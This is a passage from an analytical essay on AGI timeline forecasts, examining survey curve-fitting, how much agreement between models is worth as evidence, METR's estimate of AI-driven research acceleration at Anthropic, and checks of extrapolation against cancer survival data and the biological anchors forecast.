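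Each respondent gives three points on a cumulative curve. Half receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a year for each. The others receive three dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, and give a probability for each. AI Impacts then fits a gamma distribution to each person's three points, averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

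The gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters. When its shape parameter is a whole number, it is the Erlang distribution from the sequential model with known rates. Its tail falls exponentially, so each fitted curve puts little probability on extremely late dates. Adamczewski points out that nobody had justified this choice of curve.

The curve has two parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve's value was 99.98%. The worst misfits affect more than 15% of the responses. He attributes them to the fitting rule, which minimises squared errors in probability. Under this rule, an error of five percentage points counts the same at 99% as at 50%, although it represents a much larger change of belief at 99%.

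Epoch AI used the same kind of curve to fill gaps in its review, and Karnofsky's forecast shows how much the curve can add to what a forecaster said. He gave AGI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted a gamma curve to only the last two figures. The curve gives 10% by 2024 and 24% by 2030, because a gamma distribution that rises so slowly after 2060 must start with a very high hazard. Epoch AI warned that this curve probably missed important parts of his view.

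### Why the curve family matters little in the average

Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and with other standard families such as the Weibull. The individual curves changed, sometimes a great deal, but the average hardly changed. He suggests this is because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, though he admits he doesn't fully understand why it happened.

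Part of the explanation may be that AI Impacts averages probabilities, not dates. Suppose a respondent gives full automation of labour a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50, the median answers in 2023. The table shows extrapolations from three curves that pass through both points.

| Curve | Years until a 50% chance | Chance by 2110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull | about 140 | 25% |
| Gamma | about 160 | 24% |
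| Lognormal | about 230 | 21% |

The respondent's median changes by 90 years depending on the curve, but the probability for 2110 changes by only four percentage points, and the average for 2110 uses only that probability from this respondent. The choice of curve family would matter much more for reporting one person's median, or for dates far beyond those the survey asked about.

### Averaging the curves

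The averaging rule has a large effect. Averaging years instead of probabilities doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. In 2023 the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labour was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. The geometric mean of odds doesn't work either, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single one of these can determine the result.

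That leaves the mean and the median of the probabilities. Suppose five people give chances of 0%, 0%, 5%, 90% and 100% for some year. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%. For a later year they give 0%, 10%, 95%, 100% and 100%, so the mean is 61% and the median is 95%. The median curve starts lower and ends higher than the mean curve, so it gives a narrower range of dates. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted. Answers on full automation were especially polarised, with one cluster near 0% and another near 100% for 2080 and 2100.

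The table compares AI Impacts' method with Adamczewski's preferred one, which also pools the two milestones and uses flexible curves.

| Milestone | Averaging rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 80% date of 2843 has the same cause as the long tail of a weighted set of models. Each respondent's curve has a thin tail, but the people who expect very late dates dominate the far end of the average. They lose that influence under the median rule once most respondents are confident.

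The mean treats every respondent as a model with equal weight, so conditional chances calculated from the averaged curve automatically shift weight towards the respondents whom events have not contradicted. The median has no such interpretation. However, the mean heavily discounts extreme views. For these data, Adamczewski found that it roughly matches a geometric mean of odds that treats every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. He chose the median mainly for convenience and has very low confidence that it improves on the mean.

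Neither rule shows how much the respondents disagree. For 2048, when the pooled median reaches 20%, the middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60%. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%. The narrow 95% band in earlier plots showed only how precisely the survey had measured the mean.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The wording of the question affects experts' answers before anyone fits a curve to them. In 2023, respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 20 years. Those who were asked for a probability gave a median of 30% for 20 years ahead, and reached 50% only for 40 years ahead. The headline date combines both halves of the sample, so it also depends on how many people receive each version.

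Asking about tasks or occupations makes an even larger difference. The published 2023 medians are 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations (2110 in Adamczewski's table). Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the need for economic deployment, but respondents were told in both cases to consider feasibility, not adoption. An AI that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The questions also differ slightly in context. Only the tasks question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question follows a series of questions about particular jobs. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of 69 years.

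Adamczewski pooled the milestones for tasks and occupations because readers tend to remember only one. Of the seven papers he found that cited either result, six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the later date, for occupations.

### The latest survey

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results, the median date for high-level machine intelligence is 2042. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the expected wait has fallen from 45 years to 18. The date for the automation of all occupations is 2098, still 56 years later.

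AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the other surveys as very similar to the 2023 one, which makes the trend easier to trust than any single date. But the five-year shift since 2023 is smaller than the shift caused by asking experts for probabilities instead of years. AI Impacts also planned to analyse later rounds with Adamczewski's code, which offers both averaging rules. Switching rules between rounds could move the date even if experts' opinions stayed the same.

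AI Impacts sent the survey to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. This may push the forecast dates later if people at those companies expect AGI sooner than other researchers do. The respondents also answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

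## What agreement between models is evidence for

Davidson's one-goal and hundred-goal models both give AGI a chance of between 4% and 7% by 2036. The methods in the AI Futures Project's update of November 2026 all put a Superhuman AI Researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. Agreement of this kind is reassuring, and the reasoning behind the reassurance goes roughly like this:

1. Several models give the same result.
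2. The models differ in their doubtful assumptions.
3. The result therefore doesn't depend on those assumptions.
4. The result is therefore more likely to be true.

Philosophers of science call this robustness analysis. They have mostly discussed it for models of animal populations and the climate, but their objections to it apply to timeline forecasts too.

### From agreement to truth

The biologist Richard Levins made the classic case for robustness analysis in 1966. He argued that no model of a population can be general, realistic and precise at once, so biologists should study the same question with several models that simplify it in different ways. He reasoned that if models with independent simplifications lead to similar results, those results probably don't come from any one simplification.

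In 1993 Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied that the argument clearly works only when biologists know that one of the models is true but not which one. Anything that all the models imply must then be true. If every model is false, it is unclear why their agreement should be evidence, since they may agree only because they share a mistake. Timeline forecasters are in this second situation, because nobody thinks AGI literally arrives through independent yearly trials or when a time horizon crosses an exact number of hours.

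Levins answered by dividing each model into a core, C, that all the models share, and a part, V, that varies. Suppose C implies a result R when combined with V₁, with V₂, and so on. If the list V₁, V₂, … covers every possibility worth considering, then C implies R by itself. This argument is valid, and it is the best defence of inferring insensitivity from agreement. But it requires the variants to cover the real alternatives, and R is still only as credible as C.

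Michael Weisberg argued in 2006 that robustness analysis produces a conditional statement, that if a certain structure is present and nothing interferes, a certain result follows. His main example is that in many models of predators and prey, a poison that harms both species increases the prey's share of the animals. Varying the models shows that this result comes from how the two populations depend on each other. Biologists have to study a particular lake to learn whether its populations depend on each other in that way, and so whether the result holds there.

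In 2011, Wendy Parker examined several arguments that a prediction is true because climate models agree on it, and found that none of them worked for the models of the time. Climate scientists had collected the models that research groups happened to have built, rather than choosing models to cover the range of plausible assumptions. The collected models shared simplifications and sometimes parts of their design. Their agreement therefore adds less support for a prediction than the number of models suggests, although physics and observation can also support the prediction directly.

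Modellers can vary an assumption to show that a result is insensitive to it. Showing that the result is correct also requires evidence for whatever the models have in common.

### How much another model adds

Agreement between models is evidence for a result if the models are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and a method has an 80% chance of predicting arrival by then if the milestone will arrive by then and a 40% chance if it won't. One such prediction doubles the odds, which raises the probability from 20% to 33%. If six methods with independent errors all make that prediction, they multiply the odds by 64 and raise the probability to 94%.

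If all six methods depend on one measurement and go wrong only when that measurement does, together they raise the probability to 33%, the same as one method would alone. The other five guard against mistakes specific to a single method, such as the programming error in the AI 2027 model, but not against an error in the shared measurement.

Most collections of models lie somewhere between these cases. If n estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another, averaging them reduces the error as much as averaging

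n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates would.

| Correlation between errors | Six models are worth | Any number of models is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster learns less from a hundred models than from two independent ones. Nobody can measure this correlation for AGI forecasts, because that would require many past cases with known outcomes. A forecaster can instead trace where each model gets its inputs.

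### Davidson's inputs and his framework

Davidson explicitly claims that his results depend mainly on his inputs, not on his framework. He doesn't argue that 8% must be about right because many models give it.

His claim is well supported for 2036. When the models match over the first century, adding goals, putting them in order or replacing his distribution with a flat one changes the calendar-year forecast by less than a factor of two. Raising the first-trial probability from 1/1000 to 1/100 changes the forecast about sixfold.

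Many model structures give similar forecasts because every matched model puts 25% of its probability in the first century, an average of 0.25 percentage points a year. If a model spread this evenly, the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 would hold 4 points, and the chance of no AGI by 2020 would be 84%. The probability of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, would then be 4/84, or 4.8%. A different structure can give a very different forecast only if it puts much more or much less than 4 points in those sixteen years.

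In Levins's terms, the core shared by the models contains the 25% total, a fairly even spread and a forecaster who knows only that AGI hasn't arrived, while the number of goals is one of the parts that vary. The agreement follows almost by arithmetic from the core, so it is no further evidence that the core is right. The 25% comes from a first-trial probability of 1/300, which Davidson chose using reference classes he considers weak.

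The variants also don't cover all the alternatives, and Davidson notes that he examined only a few sequential models. If the forecaster knows the yearly chance for each step, or knows how many steps remain, the forecasts no longer agree for some dates. Well-informed people might prefer models with these structures.

His claim also depends on which assumptions count as inputs and which count as part of the framework. He counts the definition of a trial as an input. The table gives his rounded estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

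| First-trial probability per calendar year | Calendar years | Research effort | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 15% | 22% |

In the middle row, moving from calendar years to compute raises the forecast almost fourfold, more than moving from 1/300 to 1/100 does in the calendar-year column. Part of the increase arises because the compute figures in the lower two rows give half their weight to later start dates. In the top row, switching to compute changes the forecast by about one percentage point. If the unit of effort counts as part of the framework, then the framework matters a good deal unless AGI is extremely hard. So Davidson's claim holds for the number and order of goals and, within limits, for the shape of the distribution, but it is much weaker for the unit of effort.

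### Dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher

The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026 shows a different kind of agreement, between several methods applied to recent data. Lifland and colleagues used five simple extrapolations and a filtered version of the AI Futures Model to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Date | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered | February 2027 | an estimate that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold |
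| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | the recent pace of progress |
| Research uplift per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 | the recent speed-up, or staff's reports of their own productivity |
| Davidson's toy model | sometime in 2027 | the premise that better software alone can sustain accelerating progress |
| Automation levels | late 2027 | Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI performs |
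| Labour uplift | mid-2028 | staff's reports of their own productivity |

The filtered model keeps the old equations and input ranges but discards every simulated history in which AI's present contribution doesn't match the new estimate. In the capability-index method, July applies if AI made no meaningful contribution a year earlier, and December if the staff's reports are accurate.

These methods differ in structure. One simulates how automation feeds back into research, while several extend a line or an exponential curve. Some have known errors in opposite directions. Lifland and colleagues note that the simple labour extrapolation could give too late a date because it leaves out further speed-up from automation, or too early a date because it relies on self-reports.

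The models' inputs overlap much more than their structures do. The estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which the forecasters call the biggest influence on their update. They also use the filtered model to decide which settings are plausible in the research-taste extrapolation, so those two methods would not be independent even if they used different data. Two other methods can use the same chart of self-reported productivity, and the automation levels come from Anthropic.

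Without METR's study and the company's own figures, only Davidson's toy model remains. It predicts superintelligence in about a year if a "software-only singularity" occurs, meaning that AI systems improve AI software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without matching growth in hardware. Whether that will happen is a large part of what people disagree about.

### METR's study of Anthropic

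The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

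The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers statistical error within one analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis. The estimate is 1.4 when the data include every developer's models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

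The estimate also depends on models that the public can't test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it rose to 1.9 from an earlier company figure of 1.7 because unreleased models were included. In a post about the study on his blog, thezvi, Zvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate.

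Attributing the speed-up to AI requires a further judgement. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute with some confidence, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which matches the figure the AI Futures Project uses. With the same share, an overall rate of 1.4 implies a contribution of 1.3, and a rate of 3 implies 2.4. If AI accounts for half of a doubling, it contributes 1.4. Any error in the estimate of AI's contribution would move several of the forecast dates in the same direction.

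Surveys of Anthropic's staff give much higher numbers. In informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in the company's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Even accurate answers would describe only individual work, while the whole company's progress also depends on compute and on how well people choose experiments. The labour extrapolation therefore starts from these polls, which METR trusts less than the other evidence.

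Readers can't check most of the rest. The opening summary of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

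### How many pieces of evidence remain

The published evidence includes at least three kinds of measurement: benchmark scores, staff's reports of their own productivity, and Anthropic's record of automation. Their errors should differ, because benchmarks can reward tasks that are easy to grade, people can misjudge their own output, and a company can misclassify who did the work. All three point towards faster progress, and together they are stronger evidence of it than any one alone.

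But they all describe one company over roughly the same year, and the company produced or controlled most of the data. They are also mainly evidence about the present rate of progress. To predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, each method has to add an assumption about how far that rate can be extrapolated, and agreement about October 2026 isn't evidence for those assumptions. It seems fairer to count the table as two or three partly independent pieces of evidence about the present, plus one conditional argument about the future, than as six forecasts.

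METR's agreement with Anthropic adds a second team of analysts but no new data. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the central estimate was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. An outside analysis of the same indicators can catch mistakes and selective reporting. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. But if the indicators are misleading, both teams will be wrong.

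Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Testing models this way is more useful than counting how many agree, because it can show that some are wrong. However, Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The finding therefore supports the claim that progress has sped up, but not the claim that AI systems doing research caused it.

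Ten days after the AI Futures update, METR published results from its own tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and that this improvement is getting harder to measure. The tests don't depend on Anthropic's internal records, so they are a partly separate check on capability, but they don't measure how fast a company's research is moving.

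The redacted material could hold further independent evidence, so readers who trust METR's judgement should give its conclusion more weight than the published figures alone justify. They still can't tell how many separate sources support it. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's team had some internal disagreements but settled on an estimate of about double.

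### A result that the earlier model found unlikely

The most aggressive model-based distribution in the AI Futures Project's August update, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026. To explain the miss, the forecasters considered changes to both the inputs and the model. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by systems close to the Automated Coder milestone.

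Others were surprised too. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Zvi was not surprised and thought the companies' public statements already suggested acceleration.

A surprise of this size can mean that either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose the true contribution of AI is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2. If METR's evidence is five times as likely under 1.7, the probability of 1.7 rises only to 17%. A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would still consider 1.2 more likely. Someone who concludes that 1.7 is right has decided, in effect, that the model's distribution was too narrow or its equations were wrong.

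This is a problem for the February 2027 date, the earliest in the table. The filtered model starts from the 1.7 and projects what happens next with the same equations that made the 1.7 so unlikely. The histories that survive the filter are unusual. In a typical one, AI systems in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher. The evidence for this is mixed. METR heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with only some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

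Lifland and colleagues partly address this by also requiring AI's contribution to have been 1.2 in May 2026. The requirement rules out many of the fastest-growing histories, which makes the forecast later. They also don't rely on the filtered model alone. That model's main advantage over the simple extrapolations is that it represents the effect of automation on later progress, so a forecaster who discards it needs another way to estimate that effect.

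### Workplace data from OpenAI and Google

The best-developed opposing interpretation uses data from outside Anthropic. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares projected time horizons with records of AI performance on real research work at two other companies. At 80% reliability, AI systems completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusted it for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.

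Projections from the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on its past relationship with METR's horizons, are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and someone who already knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for this could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap equals 20 months of progress and a threefold gap about six. A fixed gap of that size would make the forecast dates later but leave the forecasts otherwise much the same.

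Naam's more serious point is that the gap is growing. From June to October, the horizon in OpenAI's internal data rose much more slowly than either the scenario or METR's trend predicted. If that continues, no fixed correction will make a forecast based on benchmarks accurate. But the data cover only a few months, and as systems improve, researchers may give them harder tasks, which would hold down the measured success rate.

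The workplace data don't directly contradict METR's estimate, because people can work much faster with an assistant that reliably completes only 16-minute tasks, and METR describes the present speed-up as mostly assistance. The conflict is over future progress. A Superhuman AI Researcher must carry out long, poorly defined projects, and a company's progress on well-specified tasks may be weak evidence about those.

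Naam gives other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up. Judging by the public record, much of it came from catching up with the leading companies. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR found that training compute didn't grow unusually fast, which limits how much inputs can explain but doesn't rule them out, since companies also spend on staff, data and experiments.

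These two sets of evidence come from different companies and measure different things, so agreement between them would have meant more than agreement among the methods in the table. Their disagreement is a good reason for a wider range of dates than February 2027 to mid-2028.

### When a new structure changes the result

If two models of the same event give different probabilities, at most one can be right, so the spread between credible models reveals some uncertainty that a forecaster would miss by using only one. The total uncertainty can be larger than that spread, because the models can all be wrong in the same direction, whether or not they agree closely.

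Another entry in the Open Philanthropy contest that produced the ten-factor forecast for 2043 aimed to show how much a model's structure can matter. Its author, who had taught modelling in health economics, thought AI risk researchers put far more effort into refining inputs than into questioning structure. The entry is about the risk of catastrophe, not the date of AGI, but it is a rare case of a modeller changing the structure while trying to hold the inputs fixed.

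Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 model multiplies the probabilities of six steps leading to a catastrophe from AI that humans can't control, and it contains no dates. The new version simulated which would come first: such a catastrophe, a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. Each run drew dates from a survey of people concerned with AI risk, while the probabilities of the steps stayed at their averages. Over thousands of runs, the new version lowered the estimated risk from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third.

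The respondents' median date for a catastrophe was in the mid-2050s, and their median date for a solution was 2060. A model that uses only the medians always has the solution arriving too late, because it ignores the spread of possible dates. Suppose a catastrophe would come in 2040 or 2070, and a solution in 2045 or 2075, with each date equally likely and the two independent. The midpoints are 2055 and 2060, but the solution comes first in one case out of four. In the survey, about a fifth of the responses put the solution strictly before the catastrophe.

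The result shows that an estimate near 10% was sensitive to an assumption its users had rarely discussed, but not that 6.7% is closer to the truth. The author denied that the new model was better in every respect and acknowledged flaws in the survey, including ambiguous questions. The race also treats safety as a single discovery that removes all the risk, which is at least as doubtful as leaving out time. Some of the drop in the estimate came from probability moving to other disasters rather than to safety.

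The comparison also did not isolate structure completely. The new model needed dates for a solution and probabilities for other disasters as inputs, which became relevant only because the structure changed. In the new model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halves the risk, a larger effect than that of changing the structure. The old model multiplies six fixed probabilities, so the same delay has no effect on its result, and refining those probabilities would not have revealed the effect of timing.

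## Forecasts checked against outcomes

Changing a model's structure can move its estimate by a third, but only an outcome can show which version is closer to the truth, and AGI has not arrived. Forecasts in medicine are easier to check, because statisticians often extend survival curves decades beyond their data and can sometimes compare them with what happened to the patients.

### Survival curves in medicine

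Health agencies often have to decide whether to pay for a cancer drug after a trial of only a few years. The drug's value depends on how long patients live, so analysts fit a curve to the trial data and extend it over patients' lifetimes. *Comparing current and emerging practice models for the extrapolation of survival data* (Kearns, Stevenson and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews of cancer appraisals by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which makes these decisions in England. In those appraisals, the evidence covered 2.9 years on average and the extrapolation reached 25.2 years.

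The families of curves differ in how the hazard, here the chance of death, changes over time. The hazard is constant in an exponential curve, can rise or fall steadily in a Weibull or Gompertz curve, and rises and then falls in a lognormal curve. Latimer and Adler (2022) show in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* that several families can fit the same trial well and still predict very different average survival.

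Curves fitted to the same data can give very different long-run estimates. In *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data*, Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023) fitted curves to a Dutch trial of thalidomide for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in patients whose average age was 74. With at most three years of data, the estimates of average remaining life ranged from 5 to 22.5 years, depending on the curve.

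In *Comparing Survival Extrapolation within All-Cause and Relative Survival Frameworks*, Chen, Leontyeva and colleagues (2024) checked such extrapolations against decades of follow-up. They divided patients diagnosed in Sweden with one of five cancers between 1981 and 1990 into 15 groups by cancer and age. For each group, they fitted nine kinds of curve to only the first 2, 3, 5 or 10 years of follow-up, then compared the extrapolations with records up to 2020. Six kinds were standard families, and three were splines, which are flexible curves made of smoothly joined segments.

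They also used each curve in two ways. One was to extend a single hazard for deaths from all causes. The other was to split the hazard into two parts,

h(t) = h*(t) + λ(t),

where h* is the normal death rate for people of the same age and sex, and λ is the excess among the patients. The curve then has to predict only the excess, because population statistics supply the rest.

The table shows how many of the 15 groups had an estimated life expectancy within one year of the true figure. (For groups with survivors after 40 years, the comparison uses average survival over those 40 years.)

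| Curve | Hazard extended | 2 years of data | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | all deaths | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential | excess only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Gompertz | all deaths | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Gompertz | excess only | 6 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Lognormal | all deaths | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Lognormal | excess only | 8 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Spline (odds scale) | all deaths | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
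| Spline (odds scale) | excess only | 6 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With two years of data, a constant hazard for all deaths did as well as any other version. But it was within one year of the right answer for only about half of the groups, and more data didn't improve it. A one-year margin is generous for the sickest groups, since the oldest leukaemia patients lived only 1.9 years on average. No curve was reliable with only two years of data, and predictions of the share of patients alive after ten years ranged from 67 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

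With ten years of data, splitting the hazard mattered more than the choice of curve. The chance of dying typically rises soon after a cancer diagnosis, falls for some years, and then rises again as the survivors age. A curve fitted to all deaths in the first decade tends to miss the later rise. For colon cancer patients in their sixties, whose true life expectancy was 9.2 years, the three splines for all deaths gave estimates that were close to one another but 3.4 to 3.7 years too high. The same splines with a split hazard were wrong by about a month.

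Forecasts from different model families can also err in the same direction. Bullement, Willis and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of survival extrapolation in immuno-oncology using multiple pre-planned data cuts*, studied a trial of 88 patients with a rare skin cancer. Every curve they fitted to the earliest data underestimated survival at three years. The lognormal curve scored best for fit at that stage, but two years later a spline fitted clearly better. Fit to the early data was therefore a poor guide to which structure would match the later data.

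Some medical models also assume that treatment cures a fraction of patients, which resembles assigning some probability to AGI being impossible. Latimer and Adler describe NICE's appraisal of a cell therapy for leukaemia in which estimates of the cured fraction varied by 35 percentage points between models. They think it may be impossible to estimate this fraction reliably from short-term data.

These results support Davidson's caution about distant dates, but AGI forecasters are in a worse position than the Swedish statisticians. The largest cancer group had almost 30,000 patients, most of whom died during follow-up, whereas AGI is a single event that has not happened. The split hazard also worked because demographers already knew the general population's death rates. Reference classes play a similar part in Davidson's model, but nobody has comparable data on when ambitious technologies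 succeed.

### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

For intellectual problems, AI Impacts has data on how long mathematical conjectures stay open. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020), the group listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates when mathematicians posed and resolved them. It then estimated the share still open after a given number of years, allowing for those not yet resolved.

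An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the results closely. It implies a constant hazard of ln 2/117, or about 1 in 169 a year, which matches the 1/170 that Davidson uses for this reference class.

The fit is also evidence about whether a known or an unknown chance describes the data better. If conjectures varied widely in difficulty, mathematicians would resolve the easy ones first, and the hazard among the rest would fall. The table compares the exponential curve with Davidson's heavy-tailed curve for one virtual success. Both curves are in continuous time and have the same half-life.

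| Years since posed | Still open, constant hazard | Still open, widely varying difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 17% | 28% |
| 500 | 5% | 19% |
| 750 | 1% | 13% |

A close exponential fit suggests that difficulty varies less than the last column assumes. In Davidson's framework, that would be a reason to use more virtual successes. The fit also gives little support to the idea that early attempts have no chance, since there would then be few resolutions in the first decades.

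However, the two curves differ most where the evidence is weakest. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone has solved it, so the data may be missing the unsolved conjectures that would produce a heavy tail. Unusually hard conjectures may also become more famous, which could bias the data in the opposite direction. The last point in the data, at 750 years, shows no conjectures still open, but this kind of estimate always falls to zero if the item with the longest record has been resolved.

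The hazard may also no longer be constant. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Most of these are recent claims by OpenAI, and mathematicians will need time to check them. If many hold up, the yearly chance that an open conjecture is solved is now far above 1 in 169, and nothing in the earlier data indicated the change.

### The input that failed in biological anchors

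Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast is the most influential AI timeline model old enough for a partial check. Cotra used biological comparisons to estimate how much computation transformative AI would require. She then projected falling computing prices, growing spending and improving algorithms to find when developers could afford that much. The forecast's median was in the early 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

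In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that most of Cotra's model held up. Companies built far larger data centres, spending and prices developed roughly as Cotra expected, and AI improved as effective compute grew. The large error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. Together with somewhat faster growth in compute, this raises the yearly growth of effective compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold.

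To see how much each error matters, suppose AGI needs 12 orders of magnitude more effective compute than the best system of 2020, and effective compute grows at a steady rate. This is much simpler than Cotra's model, but it gives a useful idea of the errors' relative effects.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.6-fold | 22 years |
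| Epoch AI's rate for compute only | 4.7-fold | 18 years |
| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms only | 8.3-fold | 13 years |
| Epoch AI's rates for both | 10.7-fold | 12 years |

A tenfold error in the requirement would change the original figure of 22 years by less than two years, whereas the rate of algorithmic progress changes it by nine.

Cotra had said she spent the least time on this input. Her main source was the ImageNet study that Davidson also used, which found that algorithms became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. She lowered the rate because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark directly, whereas progress towards a transformative system would have to come indirectly. Later research found that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment was in the wrong direction. But even the unadjusted rate would have been too slow, giving 18 years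 in the simplified example.

### Whether the structure was also at fault

Alexander blames the input. He cites John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, published by Davidson in 2023. With Epoch AI's growth rates, that version gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043.

The model's structure also affected the forecast. Davidson's version added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median by about ten years, from Cotra's 2053 to 2043. Correcting the inputs moved it by another thirteen years.

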